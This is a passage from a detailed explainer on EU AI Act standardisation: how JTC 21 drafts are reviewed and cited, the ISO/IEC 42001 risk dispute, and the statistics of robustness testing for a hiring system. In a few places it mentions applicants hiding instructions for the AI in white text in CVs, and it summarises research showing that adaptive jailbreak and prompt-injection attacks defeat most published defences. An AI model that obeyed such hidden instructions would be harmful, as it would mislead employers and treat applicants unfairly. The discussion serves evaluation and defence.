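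Skipping the Formal Vote is now much harder to justify, because the first rules for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, a gap of about three months. If the other reviews take as long and CEN-CENELEC keep to their forecasts, the Commission could cite the risk management standard by July 2027 and the logging standard by September. Both would be early enough, so JTC 21 probably has time to answer the comments first. Skipping the vote is easier to justify for the standards on bias and datasets, which are furthest behind, but comments on those subjects are also likely to matter most.

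## How the European Commission checks what the committee agreed

A draft that wins its final vote becomes a European Standard, but it gives providers no legal benefit under the AI Act until the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission can also influence the text earlier, using some powers before drafting starts and others while the working groups write.

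### The request and the observers

The Commission first writes the standardisation request, which sets the subjects and the deadline. For AI, the request also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on their progress and on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part. When the standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the request.

Shortly after the Act became law, the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which describes what the standards should look like. The JRC warned that a document containing only guidance can't create a presumption of conformity, and that one with too many abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive". It accepted that no standard could prescribe human oversight measures for every AI system. But it expected the standard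 to define what providers should consider when they test whether their oversight works, with human participants where necessary.

This is close to what Ana wants for recruitment systems. If she were arguing in JTC 21, she could cite the brief to support "shall measure", but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because the JRC didn't specify a test or a minimum score for reviewers.

Once drafting starts, Commission officials attend the meetings. Five of the seven registered observers work in the Commission's AI Office, in the unit that supervises how the Act is implemented. They explain the law to the experts but don't draft or vote. In slides published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the JTC 21 secretariat told EU governments that the AI Office also provides "continuous assessments" of whether the drafts meet the request.

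The European Commission defends this involvement as a way to find problems early. It said that when it relied on outside consultants, standards commonly reached the end of the process with faults that led to rejection or another revision.

### The February 2025 review

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act together. About a dozen officials from the AI Office, other units and the Joint Research Centre read and commented on them. They found problems mainly with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and how they were structured and scoped.

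The Commission described these faults only in general terms, so these examples are hypothetical. A clause telling providers to "arrange suitable human review" would be too vague for an auditor to check, while one that fixed the number of reviewers for every AI system would be too rigid. If the risk management draft left all testing to the robustness draft, and the robustness draft referred back to the provider's risk management, neither draft would specify a test.

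The later review that sent the cybersecurity draft back for rewriting had a larger effect. No country had voted on the old version, so the decision was effectively the Commission's.

### The HAS assessment

The HAS ("harmonised standards") assessment formally checks whether a standard is fit for citation. The Commission can hire consultants for it, but decided to use its own staff for the AI Act. Its staff will use the consultants' checklist, which the Commission agreed on with CEN-CENELEC and already used for the February 2025 review.

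The table shows some of the criteria and how they might apply to a European standard for recruitment systems.

| Criterion | Possible effect on the recruitment standard |
|---|---|
| The requirements are coherent with EU law | The standard has to address risks to applicants |
| The text avoids interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably | The working group can't write its own definition of a term in the Act |
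| The wording is clear and leaves no room for arbitrary choices | "Arrange suitable review" would probably fail |
| Tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that anyone can verify compliance objectively | Two laboratories that test the same system should get similar results |
| Requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources | A rule on how the system displays its recommendations fits better than one on the size of the provider's staff |

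Ana could use the criterion on clear wording, since a provider that "should" measure its reviewers' performance can choose not to. But the criterion on reproducible tests helps her opponents, who argued from the start that the result would depend on how the provider sets up the test. They have a point, because a reviewer who knows that half of the recommendations are wrong will probably catch more errors than one who sees a single wrong recommendation in fifty. To satisfy both criteria, the working group would have to specify the test, including how many errors to plant and how much time reviewers get, which is a lot more work than changing one word.

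The risk management draft raises a similar problem because it lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable. The checklist doesn't specify whether this counts as room for arbitrary choices, so the result will depend on the officials' judgement.

The checklist is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that it may not interfere with technical content. Deciding whether a test is "appropriate" for demonstrating compliance is a technical judgement, even if the question comes from a legal checklist. The Commission says its staff have the necessary expertise and that the February 2025 exercise confirmed this, but nobody outside the Commission has assessed whether that is true.

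### Citation, objections and common specifications

If the assessment is positive, the Commission adopts a decision to cite the standard in the Official Journal. The one remaining way to challenge the standard is a formal objection, which only an EU member state or the European Parliament can make. They must argue that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, keep it with a restriction or withdraw it.

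Suppose Ana's national body loses the vote and the Commission cites the recruitment standard with the wording "should measure". Ana could try to persuade her government to object. The Commission might respond by restricting the citation so that it no longer covers human oversight. Providers would then have to show by other means that their oversight was adequate. But her government would have to argue that the standard falls short of the Act, not just that another test would be better. The government would also be asking the Commission to reconsider a text that its own staff had recently approved.

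Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows the Commission to write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver a text that doesn't comply with the request or adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission can do so only if it has not cited a standard on the subject and doesn't expect to within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but unlike a harmonised standard, they require a provider that uses another method to justify that it is at least equivalent.

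CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so the Commission probably has grounds to write its own specifications for some subjects. In February 2026 it said that it had no plans to do so, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. This power may affect the negotiations even if it is never used, since members who block a text risk having the Commission write one instead.

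### Two meanings of "risk"

The Commission's most important known decision on an AI standard was to reject ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems that SC 42 published in December 2023. JTC 21 had no equivalent at the time. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office had indicated by May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act. The Commission later explained that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally on the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of a management system.

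ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens this to "effect of uncertainty", but it is still a standard for managing an organisation, which sets its own objectives for AI. The effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

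Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and 50,000 people a year apply through it. The company discovers that the system wrongly rejects 400 qualified people a year because they took time off to look after a child. Most of them will never find out why. The company expects two of them to complain successfully, which would cost it €50,000 each. Retraining the system would cost €300,000.

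| | Risk to the company's objectives | Risk of harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| What the company counts | €100,000 in expected costs | 400 people who lose a fair chance of a job |
| Whether it has to retrain the system | No, if it is willing to accept the cost | Yes, if retraining is technically feasible and would reduce the harm |
| Whether a fault that only delays its invoices counts | Yes | No |

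If the company considers only its finances, it can record the risk, accept it and save €200,000. But under Article 9 of the Act, it must eliminate or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, and be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable. Expecting few complaints doesn't change these duties, because the 400 people are harmed whether or not they complain.

The example slightly understates what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Organisations must also assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, and consider the results when they assess risks. A company with fair treatment among its objectives would probably retrain the system under either definition. But that depends on which objectives the company chooses, and the Act doesn't let it choose them.

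The dispute was about whose losses count, which no experiment could have settled and the EU's legislators had already decided. The Commission was therefore in a good position to overrule an international consensus, though it would be in a much weaker one if the question were how often people notice a machine's mistakes.

### EN 18286, the replacement

CEN-CENELEC say EN 18286, which covers Article 17, sets out requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector.

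The Public Enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, about two weeks after the working group agreed unanimously. It ended in January with the draft's defeat. In Germany, DIN listed the bilingual draft as open for public comment until 20 April, though the working group had already met in March about the disputed answers. The revised standard came out in July.

The standard took legal effect on 14 October under Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es dates the Commission's announcement of the citation to 19 October, so the presumption of conformity began five days before the announcement.

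The national bodies rejected JTC 21's draft even though the group's experts all agreed on the text and AI Office officials had followed its drafting closely. The Commission's staff were checking whether the draft fitted the Act, while the national bodies could vote against it for any reason, including that it was impractical or expensive.

The citation also suggests that officials apply the checklist with some flexibility. The criterion on product requirements discourages standards about how a company organises its work, and EN 18286, as a quality management standard, is almost entirely about that. But Article 17 requires a quality management system, so rejecting the standard for that reason would have made little sense.

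The presumption covers only Article 17. CEN-CENELEC note that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but a provider that follows it fully must still show separately that its product meets the Act's requirements on those subjects.

### The proposed new regulation

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation to replace the one from 2012. It wants to cut the average time needed to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). JTC 21 took less than four years with EN 18286, which was cited about three years and five months after the Commission's first AI request, although the Commission may count from a different starting point.

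The proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, which it presents as a "targeted fallback measure". *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the proposal would also make more use of specifications from outside the official standards bodies, under certain conditions. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised technical work. A company could use interim documents to support its claim of conformity while a full standard was still in development.

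The last of these changes could affect how committees handle disagreements. At present only a full standard can give the presumption of conformity, so members have a reason to weaken a disputed sentence to keep the standard. If an interim document had some legal value, members could publish the disputed test in one, see how well it works and add it to the standard later. How useful this would be depends on how much legal value the final law gives interim documents.

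The greater use of outside specifications is harder to judge. A specialist group might write a better test than a committee short of technical experts. But such a group needn't have national delegations, a public enquiry or a duty to answer every comment, so whether the change is an improvement would depend largely on the conditions the EU attaches.

European and national standards bodies would also have stronger obligations to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can participate effectively. The reform would introduce new transparency and accountability requirements, and free access to standards developed under EU law through dedicated repositories. Adach lists a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation among the other ideas, and expects the reform to benefit open-source organisations significantly.

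Small firms have been less enthusiastic about the proposal. Their European association, SMEunited, warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that it could reduce their role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, SMEunited joined two other organisations in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomes the Commission's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

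Common specifications were controversial before the proposal came out. KAN, which represents workplace safety interests in German standardisation, recalls in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that it published a critical assessment in October 2024. The Commission had separately proposed to allow common specifications under more product laws. In *Common Specifications*, the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium warned that adopting them before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It also pointed out that the copyright questions were unresolved.

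The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and they may change it a lot. The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, so JTC 21 will probably have to finish many of its standards under the current regulation.

### Public protection or administrative control?

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best argument for the Commission's review. Experts from dozens of countries had agreed on a standard that suited many organisations, but a hiring company could have followed it and still accepted a risk that the Act requires it to reduce. Job applicants had no vote in SC 42, and most had never heard of it. Since a cited standard shifts the burden of proof in the company's favour, it seems reasonable for a public authority to check the text first. The European Ombudsman took the Commission's substantive review into account when she found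 no maladministration by the Commission.

Peter Brown argues the opposite in an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. He argues that standards get their authority from open, consensus-driven work, and that writing them solely to implement regulation is "a recipe for disaster" because it separates markets that standards are supposed to connect. In his account, the Commission's impatience led CEN and CENELEC to give the work to a smaller and less accountable group. SC 42 responded by pausing its parallel development of standards with JTC 21. He also points out that countries outside Europe have no vote on European standards that affect their companies.

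Some of this now looks overstated. JTC 21's working groups kept reviewing the drafts that the small group was supposed to finish, and the committee has not yet used the shortcut around the Formal Vote. The pause doesn't seem to have stopped all joint work either, since the logging standard led by SC 42 was in a European Public Enquiry until February 2026. Brown would also like the EU to make more use of existing international standards, but this can be difficult because a standard that works well for trade, such as ISO/IEC 42001, may not meet a law's requirements.

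He is more convincing about where the pressure comes from. A national body that calls a test unsuitable has to put its objection in writing, and the working group has to answer it. The national body also has only one vote. None of these rules apply when the AI Office gives advice in a meeting, and every expert in the room knows that the Commission decides whether to cite the standard.

The Commission could deal with much of the problem by publishing its assessments and the reasons for them. Researchers could then see whether it had rejected a test because of the Act or because a dozen officials found it unconvincing. The February 2025 review would be a good place to start, because the working groups have since rewritten many of the drafts and the comments probably have little commercial value left.

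## A worked case: how much robustness testing is enough

Suppose the company that sells the hiring system takes 1,000 old CVs, adds a typo to each and runs them through the system again. The recommendation changes for four of them. Neither the AI Act nor SC 42's documents on robustness set a numerical limit for such changes, and JTC 21 has not yet released a robustness draft for public comment.

### What Article 15 asks for

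Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, inside it or in its surroundings. Providers can achieve this through measures such as backup systems and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider has to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the system fail.

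A provider can argue that an "appropriate" level lets it stop once the remaining failures do little harm, while an authority can reply that "as resilient as possible" requires it to continue as long as the system can still improve. The legislators seem to have known that there was no agreed way to measure any of this, because Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods.

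Article 13 requires the provider to tell its customers what level of robustness it tested for. An employer could therefore compare two hiring systems and turn down the weaker one, but job applicants, who bear the consequences, don't get that choice.

This leaves plenty to disagree about, starting with which disturbances the tests should cover. Typos are an obvious choice for a hiring system, but the provider could also test unusual layouts, CVs translated from another language, or instructions to the system that an applicant has hidden in white text.

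People can also disagree about how to measure the effect. In the typo test, two of the four changed recommendations might correct earlier mistakes while the other two introduce new ones. An accuracy test would then show no change, while a count of changed recommendations would give a failure rate of 0.4%. Even if everyone agrees on the measure, someone has to decide what rate is acceptable, and it isn't obvious whether that should be the committee, a sector regulator or the provider.

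*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the AI Act, separates the disturbances a system must withstand ("robustness to what") from the aspects of performance that should stay stable ("robustness of what"). Both depend on the use case, the data and the model, so on this view robustness is not a fixed property of a system.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

SC 42's main work on the question is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. ISO (2021) published Part 1, a technical report that surveys existing methods and groups them as statistical, formal or empirical (field trials, for example). CEN-CENELEC (2023) published the European version, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2023*. Since a technical report can't contain requirements, members could agree on it without agreeing on which method a provider should use.

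Part 2 is a full standard on formal methods, which try to prove that a network is robust. National bodies voted on the draft between July and October 2022, according to its cover (ISO, 2022), and the standard came out in August 2023.

Part 3 covers statistical methods, which estimate robustness from tests. SC 42 issued the draft in December 2025, and the vote ran until 27 April 2026. ISO lists the vote as closed but gives no result. ETUC's newsletters list the draft as a project of JTC 21's engineering group, with ISO/IEC in the lead, so a European version may follow.

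Writing separate parts probably made agreement easier, because supporters of proofs and supporters of testing each got their own document. But it also left the series without guidance on when testing is enough and when a provider needs a proof. The series also covers only neural networks, while Article 15 applies to every high-risk AI system.

### What a formal proof guarantees

In its introduction to Part 2, ISO (2023) contrasts demonstrating robustness through statistics with proving it. A formal method treats the network as a mathematical function and tries to prove a statement about all the inputs in some region. The region is often everything within a certain distance, or radius, of one input. For a network f, an input x and a radius ε, the statement is:

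f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The term ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the input. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If the radius is 2, each number can go up or down by as much as 2, so it can take up to five values, and there are about 5 to the power of 150,528 possible photos. Testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them, while a proof covers them all.

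According to the catalogue entry for ISO (2023), a formal tool can also find a counterexample, meaning an input within the radius that changes the output, or stop without an answer. An inconclusive result isn't evidence of a fault, because the calculations get harder as networks grow and the tool may have run out of time.

A proof of this kind is very strong within the radius, but it applies to one input at a time. If the company proves that an error of up to three months in Maria's recorded work experience can't change her recommendation, it has learned nothing about the next applicant. The proof also doesn't show that Maria's recommendation was right, since a system that rejects everyone would be just as stable.

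Many ordinary changes also fall outside the radius. A person will hardly notice if a photo moves one pixel to the left, but the pixel values along every sharp edge may change by far more than 2. Changes to text are even harder to describe this way, because there is no obvious sense in which one word is "within 2" of another.

Someone also has to choose the radius. A proof can show that the network is stable up to a radius of 2, but no formal method can determine whether the standard should require 2 or 8, which might be what the committee was arguing about.

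### How many tests are enough

A provider that relies on testing faces a different problem, because a system can pass every test and still have faults. The value of a clean record depends on how many tests were run.

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and the provider picks n of those inputs at random, independently of each other. The chance that the system passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the provider needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

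(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 0.1%, the provider needs to run 2,995 tests. The table also shows how many tests the provider needs if it allows for one failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

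A handy approximation for the middle column is three divided by the failure rate.

The hiring system handles 50,000 applicants a year, so a failure rate of 0.1% would affect about 50 of them. The company receives 2,995 applications in roughly three weeks, so the test is practical. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 60 years' worth of applicants.

In the typo test, the system failed on four CVs out of 1,000. The measured rate is 0.4%, but at 95% confidence the company can only say that the true rate is below about 0.9%.

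If the company runs 2,995 tests and one fails, it can no longer claim a failure rate below 0.1%, only one below about 0.16%. One failure in 4,742 tests would support the 0.1% claim, but only if the company had planned to run that many from the start. If it stops at 2,995 when there are no failures, and continues to 4,742 after one failure in the hope of no more, a system that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

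The company could fix the fault instead, but that would create a new system, and the earlier results apply to the old one. Repeating the same tests would mostly show that it had fixed that particular fault, so it needs 2,995 new ones.

It could also cheat, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose it trains 20 versions of the system, all with a true failure rate of 0.1%, gives each its own set of 2,995 tests, and sells one that passes all of its tests. There is a 64% chance that at least one version will pass by luck. An auditor who sees only that version's results can't tell that this happened.

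The rule can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. Its provider could fairly object to a committee that required a perfect record, and would do better under a rule that allowed some failures in a larger test.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The figures hold only if the tests are independent. Suppose the company takes 300 CVs and makes ten versions of each with different typos, giving 3,000 tests. If the system fails on one version of a CV, it may tend to fail on the others too, in which case the 3,000 tests provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones. Even with no failures, the company might then be able to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but not 0.1%.

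They also assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the system fails on 2% of applicants with a career break and 0.02% of everyone else. If 1% of the CVs in the test have a career break, the overall failure rate is 0.04%, well below 0.1%. An employer then uses the system to recruit for a return-to-work scheme, where 10% of applicants have a career break. The failure rate rises to 0.22%, although the system is the same. More tests on the original mix of CVs would have made the 0.04% estimate more precise, but it still would not have applied to the scheme.

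Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't choose inputs at random. If a system fails on one input in a million, an applicant who automatically tries a million random variations of a CV has a 63% chance of finding one that works. Someone who learns from each attempt will usually need far fewer tries.

An evaluation can also be too easy because it uses old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are ways of getting a language model to ignore its rules or follow an outsider's instructions. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original tests may have been accurate about the attacks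 they included, but they weren't evidence of how well a defence would work against someone trying to get around it.

### What SC 42's statistical draft requires

The draft of Part 3, ISO (2025), follows a system from its first design to its retirement. At the start, the provider specifies the "domain" in which it intends the system to work and the disturbances the system should withstand. It also sets and justifies thresholds. If it can't set a threshold that early, it must set it during development, after measuring the system's baseline performance.

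The provider then tests each disturbance separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations. For the hiring system, that could mean typos, then unusual layouts, then both in the same CV. Once the system is in use, the provider must regularly collect representative data and check it against the same thresholds. High-risk applications need more frequent checks, but the provider decides how often based on its risk assessment.

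ISO distinguishes unusual inputs inside the domain from inputs outside it. In the draft's example of a speech recognition system for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is a disturbance inside the domain, and Austrian German is outside it. A change in the proportions of men and women among the speakers is also a robustness concern, much like the change in the mix of applicants. The provider has to document which kind of robustness it is assessing, but it defines the domain itself. A company could therefore avoid the most difficult test by leaving translated CVs out of the hiring system's domain, as long as it documented the exclusion.

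The draft offers five ways to measure robustness:

| Method | What the provider measures | How it reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | How much worse the system does under unusual conditions | Compares the drop with its own threshold |
| Targeted test | The share of tests that fail after a specific change, such as a typo | Compares the share with its own threshold |
| Separability | An estimate of the smallest change that would alter a decision | Only compares one system with another |
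| Reliability engineering | The probability of breaking a robustness property, including through rare events | Compares the probability with its own threshold |
| Curvature | How simple the shape of the network's outputs is | Only compares one system with another |

A targeted typo test only checks whether the answer changes, so it can be run without knowing the correct recommendation for each CV. A test of performance drop needs the correct recommendations, but it can reveal that the system does badly on a whole group of CVs. A provider that can choose between the methods has an incentive to pick the one that makes its system look better, although it has to set the threshold before seeing the result.

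Some of the reliability methods measure a network's uncertainty about its answers and treat low uncertainty as a sign of robustness. Low uncertainty seems like weak evidence by itself, since networks can be confidently wrong, especially on adversarial examples.

For the three methods that use thresholds, the threshold must reflect the task, the context, existing knowledge and good practice. The system counts as robust if its measured result is below the threshold.

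The draft has a serious gap because it applies the threshold to the measured failure rate. Suppose the company sets a threshold of 0.1% and runs 100 tests without a failure. Its measured rate is 0%, so it passes, even though the true rate could be almost 3%. SC 42 requires representative data and wants the domain covered as far as possible, and a strict auditor could object to such a small test on those grounds. But the draft doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a confidence level, and it doesn't require the provider to compare the threshold with the upper end of the plausible range for the true rate.

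The section on adversarial attacks is very short. It suggests measuring how often the system fails when an attacker can change the input by up to a fixed maximum, but doesn't specify that maximum. It names some standard methods of attack, and the test doesn't cover new methods an attacker might invent.

In the draft, SC 42 acknowledges that statistical methods are "not sound", meaning that they cannot guarantee the absence of failures as a proof can. It recommends them because they can explore far more of the possible inputs.

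### The missing European standard

JTC 21 originally planned a single trustworthiness framework covering logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu, a funding scheme, appealed in *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* for experts on those two topics to join the work. The committee then split the framework in two, with accuracy and robustness in Part 2, prEN 18229-2.

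In December 2025, ETUC expected the Public Enquiry on Part 2 to begin on 11 February 2026. In January, the working group dealt with the last requests to reconsider its answers, and it was due to send the text to the Commission in February. The Serbian standards body's record, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), lists a further procedural step on 5 May but no enquiry.

By July, ILNAS listed prEN 18229-2 under a new title, "Transparency", and had no entry for accuracy or robustness. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, two new projects began on 4 August: Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. The robustness standard is therefore now prEN 18229-5.

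The records are confusing because some are out of date. DIN still lists prEN 18229-2 with "Accuracy and robustness" in the title, an abstract about transparency and a draft dated January 2027. Judging by the abstract, that draft won't contain the robustness requirements. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published non-binding advice for providers to use until the standards are ready, and its *Robustness guideline* also refers them to prEN 18229-2.

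The latest public records show no announcement of a Public Enquiry on robustness, so there are no national votes or public comments to report. The experts' comments from the winter are confidential. Neither JTC 21 nor the Commission has explained the split. The Commission may have objected to the text, as it did with cybersecurity, or the committee may have wanted to finish the transparency part first.

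Only the intended scope is public. An older version, still in the Serbian record, covered "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular domains and applications. The scope that members approved in autumn 2025 covered terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, was not specific to any sector, and no longer mentioned the method. The method may still have been in the text itself, but if the committee dropped it, a provider would have lost the part most useful for working out what level is "appropriate" for its own product.

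The new project will probably be too late for the AI Act's first rules on high-risk systems. EN 18286, the quality management standard, took eleven and a half months from the start of its Public Enquiry to its legal effect, and the risk management draft spent about five months with the Commission before its own enquiry. At that pace, even a robustness text finished by 4 August 2026 would take effect in late December 2027, a few weeks after those rules start to apply. JTC 21 could save time by skipping the Formal Vote, but it would then leave comments on one of the most disputed subjects for a later version.

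### Other documents on testing

Robustness also overlaps with other European drafts. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples and manipulated training data, according to the scope listed on StandICT.eu. That draft applies if an applicant hides instructions in a CV. If a strange phrase gets into the CV by accident and confuses the system in the same way, the robustness standard applies instead. The bias draft also matters if the system fails mostly on people with career breaks, so a provider could need all three to deal with one weakness.

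In SC 42, a joint group on testing is writing the ISO/IEC TS 42119 series. Part 2 gives an overview of how to test AI systems, and Part 3 covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. Both were close to publication in November 2025, according to ETUC. Part 7, on red teaming, and Part 8, on the quality of systems that generate text from prompts, were still in development. ILNAS listed the whole series as under development in July 2026, though it may have been referring only to the later parts.

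In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. This accounts for attackers better than random tests do, because the team can change its approach when something doesn't work. But it doesn't produce a failure rate. If a red team finds three ways to fool the hiring system in a week, nobody can work out how many applicants will find one. If it finds none, the system may be robust or the team may not have been very good.

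The 42119 documents are technical specifications, so they can't become harmonised standards, but the one on red teaming could still influence what counts as good practice, and so what an auditor expects to see. Other projects deal with specific tasks. ETUC describes a draft on natural language processing, ISO/IEC 23282, with guidance on choosing, applying and interpreting evaluation methods. JTC 21 is preparing a similar standard for computer vision. These may do more than a general robustness standard to settle which measure to use.

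### Who ended up deciding what

The table shows how the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 deals with each dispute. JTC 21 may decide differently in its own standard.

| Dispute | Answer in the draft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider have to set a threshold before testing? | Yes, with a justification | Fixed requirement |
| Does it have to test combinations of disturbances? | Yes, if they are meaningful | Fixed requirement |
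| Which disturbances count? | Those the provider identifies for its intended domain | Chosen and justified by the provider |
| Which measure should it use? | Any of several that suit the task | Menu of methods |
| What failure rate is acceptable? | One based on the context and good practice | Chosen and justified by the provider |
| How often should it repeat the tests in use? | As often as its risk assessment calls for | Chosen and justified by the provider |
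| How many tests does it need, and at what confidence? | None given | Silence |
| How strong an attacker should it assume? | Up to a fixed maximum, with no value | Silence |

The fixed requirements all concern procedure. An auditor can check that the company wrote down its threshold before the test, but the draft has little guidance for judging whether the threshold was adequate.

### Should the provider set the threshold?

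The case against a single number is strong. A failure rate of 0.1% on CVs with typos might be tolerable, especially if a person reviews the recommendations. The same rate would mean about 86 wrong readings a day for a monitor that checks a patient's heart rhythm once a second. Experts on hospital equipment also know much more than a general AI committee about what a wrong reading does to a patient. And a number that looks strict in 2027 could look lax two years later, while a committee might take years to change it.

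The provider also knows its own system best, but it has an interest in a threshold that the system can meet. Suppose two companies sell identical hiring systems that fail 2% of the time. One sets its threshold at 1% and the other at 3%, and both give a respectable justification. Only the second system counts as robust, so the company with the stricter threshold is worse off.

If JTC 21 takes the same approach and the Commission cites the standard, the second company will have the presumption of conformity, and an authority that thinks 3% is too high will have no agreed number to cite. The standard would specify how to test but not what result is adequate, which is the question the Act left to it. The JRC's warning about abstract requirements seems to apply here, and the Commission's staff could also object that letting providers choose their own threshold leaves room for arbitrary choices.

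*Lost in Vagueness* proposes a layered system of general standards and more specific ones for particular contexts. It notes that the Commission's request already calls for at least a range of technical options that providers can weigh in light of a system's purpose, and it criticises the planned standards for not yet offering that much detail. Sector committees could set thresholds for medical devices or recruitment that take into account the consequences of failure in each. However, this would mean writing more standards, and JTC 21 has had trouble finding enough experts for the general ones.

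SC 42's draft could support something similar without new legal mechanisms. A threshold has to reflect good practice, so if a medical regulator published a recommended failure rate for heart monitors, a provider that ignored it would struggle to justify its own figure.

The case for flexibility is much weaker for the number of tests. The acceptable failure rate depends on the product, but a hundred tests without a failure can't show a rate below 0.1% for any product, whether it's a heart monitor or a hiring system. The committees could leave the acceptable rate open and still require every provider to report how many independent tests it ran, how many failed and the highest failure rate consistent with the result. Providers might object to the cost of larger tests, but a small firm could run fewer tests and make a weaker claim.

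### Do the tests predict failures in use?

A requirement like that would make the results less misleading, but they would be useful only if success in the tests carried over to real conditions. Research on whether it does is mixed, and much of the best-known work is about image classifiers.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise, and others came from natural differences between sets of photos. Models that performed better under the artificial changes often did little or no better under the natural ones. If the same is true of hiring systems, a company could train its system to ignore typos and barely improve its handling of the untidy CVs people actually send.

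*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) reported more encouraging results. Larger models and training on artificially altered images could help with some real-world changes, including real blur, but no method tested helped consistently with every kind of change. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since a test with artificial blur could help predict how a model handles real blur but be almost useless for predicting how it handles unfamiliar objects or a different camera. That supports SC 42's decision to make providers specify each disturbance, and is a reason to distrust any overall robustness score.

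Evidence from systems in use is more worrying, although it concerns accuracy more than robustness. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals were using. The developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a standard scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the hospital in the study, the model scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Some of the gap may be due to differences between hospitals, or to differences in how the developer and the researchers defined sepsis and timed the predictions.

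These studies are several years old, and today's models are far larger and more capable, so the exact results may not carry over. Still, the sepsis case suggests that the most valuable requirement in SC 42's draft may be to keep collecting data after release. The hospital found the problem by checking the predictions against its own patients, and testing by the developer could not have replaced that check.

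## When agreement is evidence and when it is a bargain

SC 42's members agreed that a provider should set its robustness threshold before testing, and they produced a draft without a minimum number of tests. Someone who isn't an expert on robustness might want to know how far to trust such a draft, and whether approval by most of a committee is a reason to believe a test works.

### The case for trusting a committee

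There are good reasons to treat a committee's agreement as evidence for a technical claim. Committee members know more than most people about the subject, and many work for rival companies that have reason to look for flaws in each other's proposals. National bodies also submit written objections, and the committee has to respond to each one, so a bad idea has many chances to be rejected before publication. If a company accepts a test that its own product might fail, its agreement is stronger evidence for the test than the support of a competitor whose product passes easily.

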